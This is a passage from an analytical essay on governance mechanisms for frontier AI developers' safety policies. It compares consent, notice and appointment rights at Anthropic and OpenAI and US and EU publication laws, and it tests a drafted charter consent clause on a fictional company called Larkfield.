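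OpenAI also promised Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not its shareholders' profits, on safety and security questions. The company must also give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in its corporate governance. Reducing the committee's powers would presumably require notice, but raising a risk threshold in the framework probably would not, so the attorney general might learn of it from the public announcement.

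OpenAI would need the attorneys general to agree before it could drop these undertakings, which makes them something like consent-holders. A critic quoted by Fortune predicted that OpenAI might ask them to modify the October 2025 agreement if the structure made it difficult to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price. An attorney general could reasonably agree to some changes, but the earlier charity cases, such as that of the hospital that sold R. Brinkley Smithers's treatment centre, show that a public official may settle for less than the original promise.

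The committee is only partly independent. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement gives stronger protection than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly distributing grants. But she was concerned that many foundation directors also sit on the company's board, where the potential profits are hard to ignore. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

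A legally valid use of a power over appointments can fail when the people it affects are ready to leave, as happened at OpenAI. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Employees threatened to quit, investors pressed hard for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal then left the board. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust and not a concern about safety, so the episode does not show what would happen if a board refused consent on safety grounds.

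Refusing an amendment is less drastic than dismissing a chief executive, because nobody loses a job and the company continues under its existing rules. Employees and investors may still object if those rules delay a valuable product, but the consent-holder's decision would be easier to defend. This is a good reason for a developer to add a consent right even if an outside body already chooses its directors.

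### Publication laws, and other developers

No frontier developer appears to have given an outside body a veto over changes to its safety policy. Governments have required developers to publish their policies, which is a weaker constraint.

California's thirty-day rule on changed frameworks is part of its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026. The rule generally covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025.

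The thirty days run from the change, so a developer could loosen its framework on the first of the month, release a model under the new rules on the second, and explain the change on the thirtieth. Publication can embarrass a company and gives the attorney general a text to enforce, but it does not help anyone who wanted to keep the old text.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, asks developers to send their frameworks and any updates to the EU's AI Office within five business days. As a regulator, the office can follow up with questions, but developers do not need its approval to rewrite their frameworks. European law also lets the Commission demand safety measures or restrict a model in serious cases, though these powers apply to models that are already a concern.

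A voluntary consent clause would therefore add something that neither company's structure nor these laws now supply. It could also use the laws' existing requirements. For instance, a developer already has to prepare an explanation of each material change because it must publish its reasons, and it could send that explanation to the consent-holder before the change instead of to the public afterwards.

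| Right | Kind | If the holder does nothing | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust elects and removes four of seven directors | Appointment | The directors stay, and so does any change they made | One seat needs an additional approval |
| Anthropic's trust learns of certain major actions in advance | Notice | The action goes ahead | Covers a set list of actions |
| Anthropic's trust gives its view on changes to the safety policy (2025 version) | Consultation | The board decides | The board may disregard the advice |
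| Anthropic's trust approves outside reviewers of risk reports | Consent, apparently | The company cannot use that reviewer | Does not cover the policy itself |
| Anthropic's trust agrees to conversion of its share (charter before the listing) | Consent | The share stays as it is | Others may be able to overrule the trust by another route |
| Anthropic's directors and chief executive give their views on new trustees | Consultation | The trustees choose | The trustees may disregard the advice |
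| OpenAI's foundation appoints and removes every director of the company | Appointment | The directors stay | Many people sit on both boards |
| OpenAI's safety committee orders safeguards or halts a release | Direction, which is not consent | The release goes ahead | The committee must act in time |
| Delaware's attorney general learns of major governance changes at OpenAI | Notice | The change goes ahead | May not cover changes to the safety policy |
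| The attorneys general agree to changes in OpenAI's undertakings | Consent, in effect | The undertakings stay in force | They may agree to weaker terms |
| The public sees a changed safety framework under California law | Notice, after the change | The change stands | Arrives up to thirty days late |

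## A draft consent clause tested on an imagined developer

Larkfield is a fictional AI company, organised as a Delaware public benefit corporation. It wants to sell a model, but its safety policy prevents the sale. The bodies it deals with are also fictional, and the predicted outcomes are the author's analysis. No court appears to have ruled on a clause like this one.

### The policy and the first draft

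Larkfield tests each new model on 200 tasks in planning how to produce a biological weapon. Biologists grade the answers, and the model's risk score is the percentage of tasks it completes. Under the policy, Larkfield may not deploy a model that scores above 40 unless three safeguards are in place: a filter that blocks at least 95% of outside testers' attempts to get dangerous help, identity checks on customers who use the model without the filter, and controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

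In March, Larkfield 7 completes 92 tasks, a score of 46. The filter blocks only 88% of the attempts. A competitor released a similar model two weeks earlier, and each month of delay will cost Larkfield about $60 million in sales.

Two years before, the founders put a consent clause in the company's charter. They also issued a single Class S share to the Osier Institute, a nonprofit that studies biological risk. The share pays no dividend and votes only on the clause, which reads:

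> The board may loosen the Safety Policy only with the Osier Institute's prior written consent, which the Institute may refuse on its own view of the merits. If the Institute does not answer a request within thirty days, it is treated as having refused. In an urgent case, the board may make a change at once and ask for consent within the next thirty days. Nobody may amend this article without the vote of the Class S share.

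The clause is a reasonable first draft. The policy can be loosened only by consent, the institute has the wider role, and silence counts as refusal. The board also cannot repeal the clause by itself, a protection that some real consent rights lack. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's trust must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models being as risky. But the board can rewrite that policy after only consulting the trust, so it could remove the approval requirement without the trust's consent.

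### Four ways round the text

Suppose Larkfield's board votes to raise the threshold from 40 to 50, and the institute refuses consent. The vote should fail, because the clause allows no other method of amendment. In trust law it would be void. In a Delaware company it is probably only voidable, so the institute would have to sue. HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the court in the Moelis appeal applied a three-year time limit by analogy, and O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, add that later ratification can cure a voidable act. In practice, though, the institute has only hours, because the draft requires no notice and Larkfield could release the model the same day.

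The board could instead leave the Safety Policy alone and adopt a "Frontier Release Standard", with a threshold of 60, for every model trained after 1 January. The old policy would still govern the old models. This would probably work, much like decanting a trust, which a general ban on amendment does not stop. The institute could argue that the new standard loosens the old policy in substance, but Delaware's courts once let a company do by merger what it could not do by amendment.

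The decanting statutes would not apply here, because they govern the movement of trust property and a safety policy holds none, but they are still useful models for drafting. According to a comment in Justia's *2021 Colorado Code* (2021), a settlor can rule out decanting for the whole trust or only for particular provisions. Larkfield's founders could likewise protect the rules on biological risk and leave the board free to write new policies on privacy. A second trust must repeat the restrictions in the first, but no statute requires this of a company's second policy, so the clause has to require it.

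Larkfield could also transfer the weights to Larkfield Labs, a wholly owned subsidiary with no safety policy, and have it release the model. This would probably avoid the consent requirement too, because the draft restricts only changes to Larkfield's own policy. A court can often recover trust property from someone who received it as a gift, but that remedy wouldn't apply here because Larkfield didn't hold the weights on trust.

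A drafter could borrow some wording from the X family's deeds. Briggs and Richards quote a definition of the protected shares that includes those held through a company where the trustees have a majority of the votes. The trustees also need consent before approving anyone else's dealings in those shares. A majority test would not cover a joint venture in which Larkfield holds exactly half, so a safety clause should also apply to anyone who receives the weights.

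Redefining a term is harder to judge. Larkfield's safety officer, who interprets the policy, decides that a model "completes" a task only if its first answer is right. Larkfield 7 needed a second attempt at 24 of the 92 tasks it had completed, so its score falls from 46 to 34. The threshold is still 40, and the officer calls the decision a clarification. A court could rule either way on whether the decision loosened the policy.

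Disputes like this are likely even when everyone is honest. Anthropic's policy also has a staff officer interpret it. In April 2026 the company revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research, and said the revisions were mostly clarifications but that some were substantive. It revised the same threshold again in July, explaining that the idea had been hard to define precisely. An outsider with a veto over "loosening" would have had to decide whether either revision counted.

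The proper purpose rule would bar a trustee from redefining a word to escape a restriction, though someone would have to prove the motive. The rule does not apply to Larkfield's officer, who is not a trustee and owes the institute no such duty. The X family's protectors avoid part of this problem because they decide which additional shares need their consent. The institute could similarly control definitions, and a numerical test would make its decisions easier to predict.

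### Four ways round the institute

In June the Osier Institute runs out of money and closes. The draft names no successor, so the consent requirement might block every change for ever or might lapse, as Helen Marsh's might have if David Orr had died. A court can fill a vacant fiduciary office under trust law, but it has no obvious power to choose a new shareholder for a company, so trust law helps only if someone holds the share on trust. Otherwise the share would pass with the institute's other assets, perhaps to a university that has no interest in using it. If Larkfield had been paying most of the institute's bills, it could also have caused the vacancy.

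The urgent exception is the easiest way for Larkfield to avoid the consent requirement. At noon the board declares the competitor's release an urgent case and raises the threshold to 50, and by one o'clock Larkfield 7 is on sale. The board asks for consent on the thirtieth day, and the institute refuses on the sixtieth. By then Larkfield has made $120 million, and people seeking dangerous help have had two months to get it from the model.

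The article *Trustees and Third Party Powers* distinguishes a consent, which the trustee needs before acting, from a veto, where the act stands until an outsider strikes it down. The exception for urgent cases weakens the institute's consent to a veto. In the X family's deeds, protectors may replace trustees in an emergency, and the protectors alone decide whether there is one. Larkfield's clause should likewise let the institute decide whether there is an emergency, because the board has an interest in finding one.

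Larkfield could also use money to get the institute's consent. It already provides $4 million of the institute's $5 million annual budget. Larkfield offers $30 million for a new laboratory and mentions that it is reviewing its grants, and the institute consents to a threshold of 50. If the institute were a fiduciary, a court would have grounds to set the consent aside under the rules against profits and conflicts of interest. But a shareholder can generally vote in its own interest, so the consent is probably valid. Trust law again provides no remedy while the institute holds the share for itself.

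Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers are a useful starting point for a conflict rule. Neither the reviewing organisation, nor the people who carry out the review, nor anyone above them in the organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals must not have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company. Anthropic also tries to avoid reviewers that depend entirely on it and similar companies for revenue. The Osier Institute would come close to failing that last test.

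Finally, Larkfield asks the Court of Chancery to release it from the clause, arguing that competitors' models now score 70 and that the founders never imagined this. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a court can change a trust's terms because of circumstances the settlor did not anticipate, and the settlor cannot exclude that power. Delaware's corporation statute appears to have no general equivalent for charters, so the request would probably fail, and the clause is stronger here than it would be in a trust. Larkfield would do better to argue for a narrow reading of "loosen", or a shareholder might claim that the clause takes too much power from the board. That claim is weakest against a term in the charter, which is a good reason for having put the clause there.

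The remedy for bribery makes this last route easier. If the founders move the share into a purpose trust, so that its holder has a duty to refuse bad changes, the court may be able to modify that trust. Delaware's rule for purpose trusts, unlike the uniform code's, applies unless the trust document provides otherwise, so the document may be able to limit the court's power. The document should also record that the founders expected competitors to be less careful, which would make it hard to call this unforeseen.

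### The revised clause

The charter still contains the clause. A separate trust document governs the share, and a contract between Larkfield and the institute covers fees, secrecy and access to test results.

> 1. Larkfield must keep a Safety Policy that covers every model that it, or a company it controls, trains or releases. Every version must state a numerical threshold, the test behind it and the safeguards that a model above the threshold needs.
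> 2. Nobody may loosen the Safety Policy, whether by amending it, adopting another policy, interpreting it or any other means, without the Osier Institute's prior written consent. This method is exclusive, and later approval does not cure a missing consent.
> 3. A change loosens the policy if it raises the threshold, weakens a safeguard, replaces a number with general words, or lowers the score of any of Larkfield's last three models by more than two points. Larkfield must send the Institute every change, even one it thinks needs no consent, ten working days before the change takes effect. The Institute decides within five working days whether the change loosens the policy.
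> 4. Larkfield may give a model's weights only to someone who has agreed with the Institute to follow the Safety Policy.
> 5. The Institute has thirty days to answer a request for consent, starting when it receives the full text, the test results and the reasons. It may refuse on its own view of the merits, including because the evidence is inconclusive. Silence is a refusal.
> 6. A case is urgent only if the Institute agrees, and the Institute must answer within forty-eight hours. If nobody at the Institute answers, the independent directors may unanimously let named public bodies use a model for up to fourteen days. A competitor's release is not an urgent case.
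> 7. The Institute holds the Class S share on trust, for the purpose of keeping the Safety Policy subject to independent consent. It may accept nothing from Larkfield except a fixed fee, paid three years in advance. The Fenn Fund, a public health charity, may sue to enforce the trust.
> 8. If the Institute stops acting, the share passes to the first willing body on a list of three. Nobody may loosen the policy until that body has accepted.
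> 9. The founders want this article to apply even though they expect competitors to release riskier models and expect the article to cost Larkfield money. Nobody may remove or weaken it, by amendment, merger, conversion, moving to another state or otherwise, without the vote of the Class S share.
> 10. Larkfield may adopt stricter rules at once for a stated period of up to twelve months. When the period ends, it may return to the earlier text without consent.

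| Added words | Move they answer | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "ten working days before the change takes effect" | Raising the threshold | Larkfield breaks the notice rule and releases the model first |
| "covers every model" and "adopting another policy" | A second policy | The parties dispute whether a new product is a "model" |
| "a company it controls" and the rule on weights | Moving the work to an affiliate | A partner without the weights trains a similar model on Larkfield 7's answers |
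| "interpreting it" and the two-point limit | Redefining a term | A new test is easier only for models built after it |
| "the first willing body on a list of three" | A vacancy | None of the three is willing |
| "only if the Institute agrees" | The urgent exception | The institute judges badly in forty-eight hours |
| "on trust", the fixed fee and the Fenn Fund | Pressure or payment | The institute's scientists hope for jobs at Larkfield |
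| "they want it to apply anyway" | Asking a court | A court modifies the trust, or the legislature changes the statute |
| "by amendment, merger, conversion, moving to another state or otherwise" | An affiliate created by merger | A court reads the list narrowly |

Under the two-point limit, the officer's new definition would have needed the institute's consent, because it lowered Larkfield 7's score by twelve points. A limit of zero would be simpler, but then every small correction to the test would need consent too.

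The fallback for urgent cases adapts an arrangement from the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Wagner v. BRP Group, Inc.* (2024). A founder with a right to approve company actions had limited that right by agreeing to consent whenever all eight independent directors, voting together at a meeting, found an action to be in the company's interests. Larkfield's veto is a check on the company, so giving the company's directors the same general override would defeat the purpose. The fallback covers only a few users for fourteen days, and only when nobody at the institute answers. For example, it would let a health agency use the model during an outbreak.

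### What the clause costs

The most visible cost is delay. If the institute takes its full thirty days to decide on Larkfield 7, Larkfield loses about $60 million in sales even if the institute consents. Larkfield can reduce the loss by asking as soon as the filter looks likely to miss its target.

Frequent small changes may be more of a burden than one large one. Anthropic published the third version of its policy on 24 February 2026 and four revisions over the next 134 days. Four consecutive thirty-day reviews would have taken 120 of those days. Some of the revisions only corrected wording or strengthened oversight, so the five-day check in Larkfield's clause would have removed much of this burden. Still, the institute needs staff who can do those checks, and Larkfield has to pay for the staff.

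The institute will also refuse some good changes. If Larkfield proposes six sensible changes a year and the institute wrongly refuses one in ten, Larkfield loses a good change about every twenty months. One of them might be a better test, and Larkfield would then have to keep measuring the wrong thing.

Inconclusive evidence makes this worse. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, describes an example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. An institute that required proof of safety before agreeing to relax the policy would have refused every relaxation during that time, while one that required proof of danger before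 refusing would have agreed to them all. The revised clause lets the institute refuse when the evidence is inconclusive. That is the right choice for a founder who fears a catastrophe more than lost sales, but some refusals will turn out to have been unnecessary.

Karnofsky's larger objection is that binding commitments are difficult to get right and can tie a company to measures that do little for safety. He wants it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", without making every change hard. A consent clause suits that aim better than a promise that can't be changed, because someone outside the company can examine the reasons for a change. But it doesn't remove the pressure on risk assessment, which is the problem he felt most directly. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed certain lines would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down. He felt enormous pressure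 to find that its models had not crossed them, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

The clause would put the same pressure on Larkfield's biologists. They gave Larkfield 7 credit for 92 tasks. If they had credited it with only 80, the model could go on sale without the safeguards. They could get that result without changing the policy, by marking twelve borderline answers as failures. None of the revised paragraphs prevents this, because applying a rule more strictly or generously doesn't change it. The contract should therefore let the institute have an outside laboratory regrade fifty randomly chosen tasks before any release.

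Larkfield could also avoid the clause by writing a vague policy. If the policy barred only "unacceptable risk" without "appropriate safeguards", the board would rarely need to loosen it. Companies also have honest reasons to write general policies. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some specific testing rules, including a sixfold safety buffer, with more general requirements because specific methods can become outdated. Its current policy mostly requires a strong argument that a model is safe and avoids fixed lists of controls, which the company had found too rigid. A consent clause gives a developer another reason to prefer general terms, because the developer may later need permission to change any number it specifies.

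The revised clause requires every version of the policy to include numbers, and it counts replacing a number with general words as loosening the policy. This protects existing numbers but cannot make the founders choose demanding ones. They might set the first threshold at 60 to avoid being constrained by their own clause. They might also hesitate to tighten the policy later because they could not reverse the change alone, so the clause lets stricter rules expire after twelve months. The institute should negotiate the threshold, the test and the safeguards before it accepts the share, because afterwards it can refuse a weaker rule but cannot demand a stronger one.
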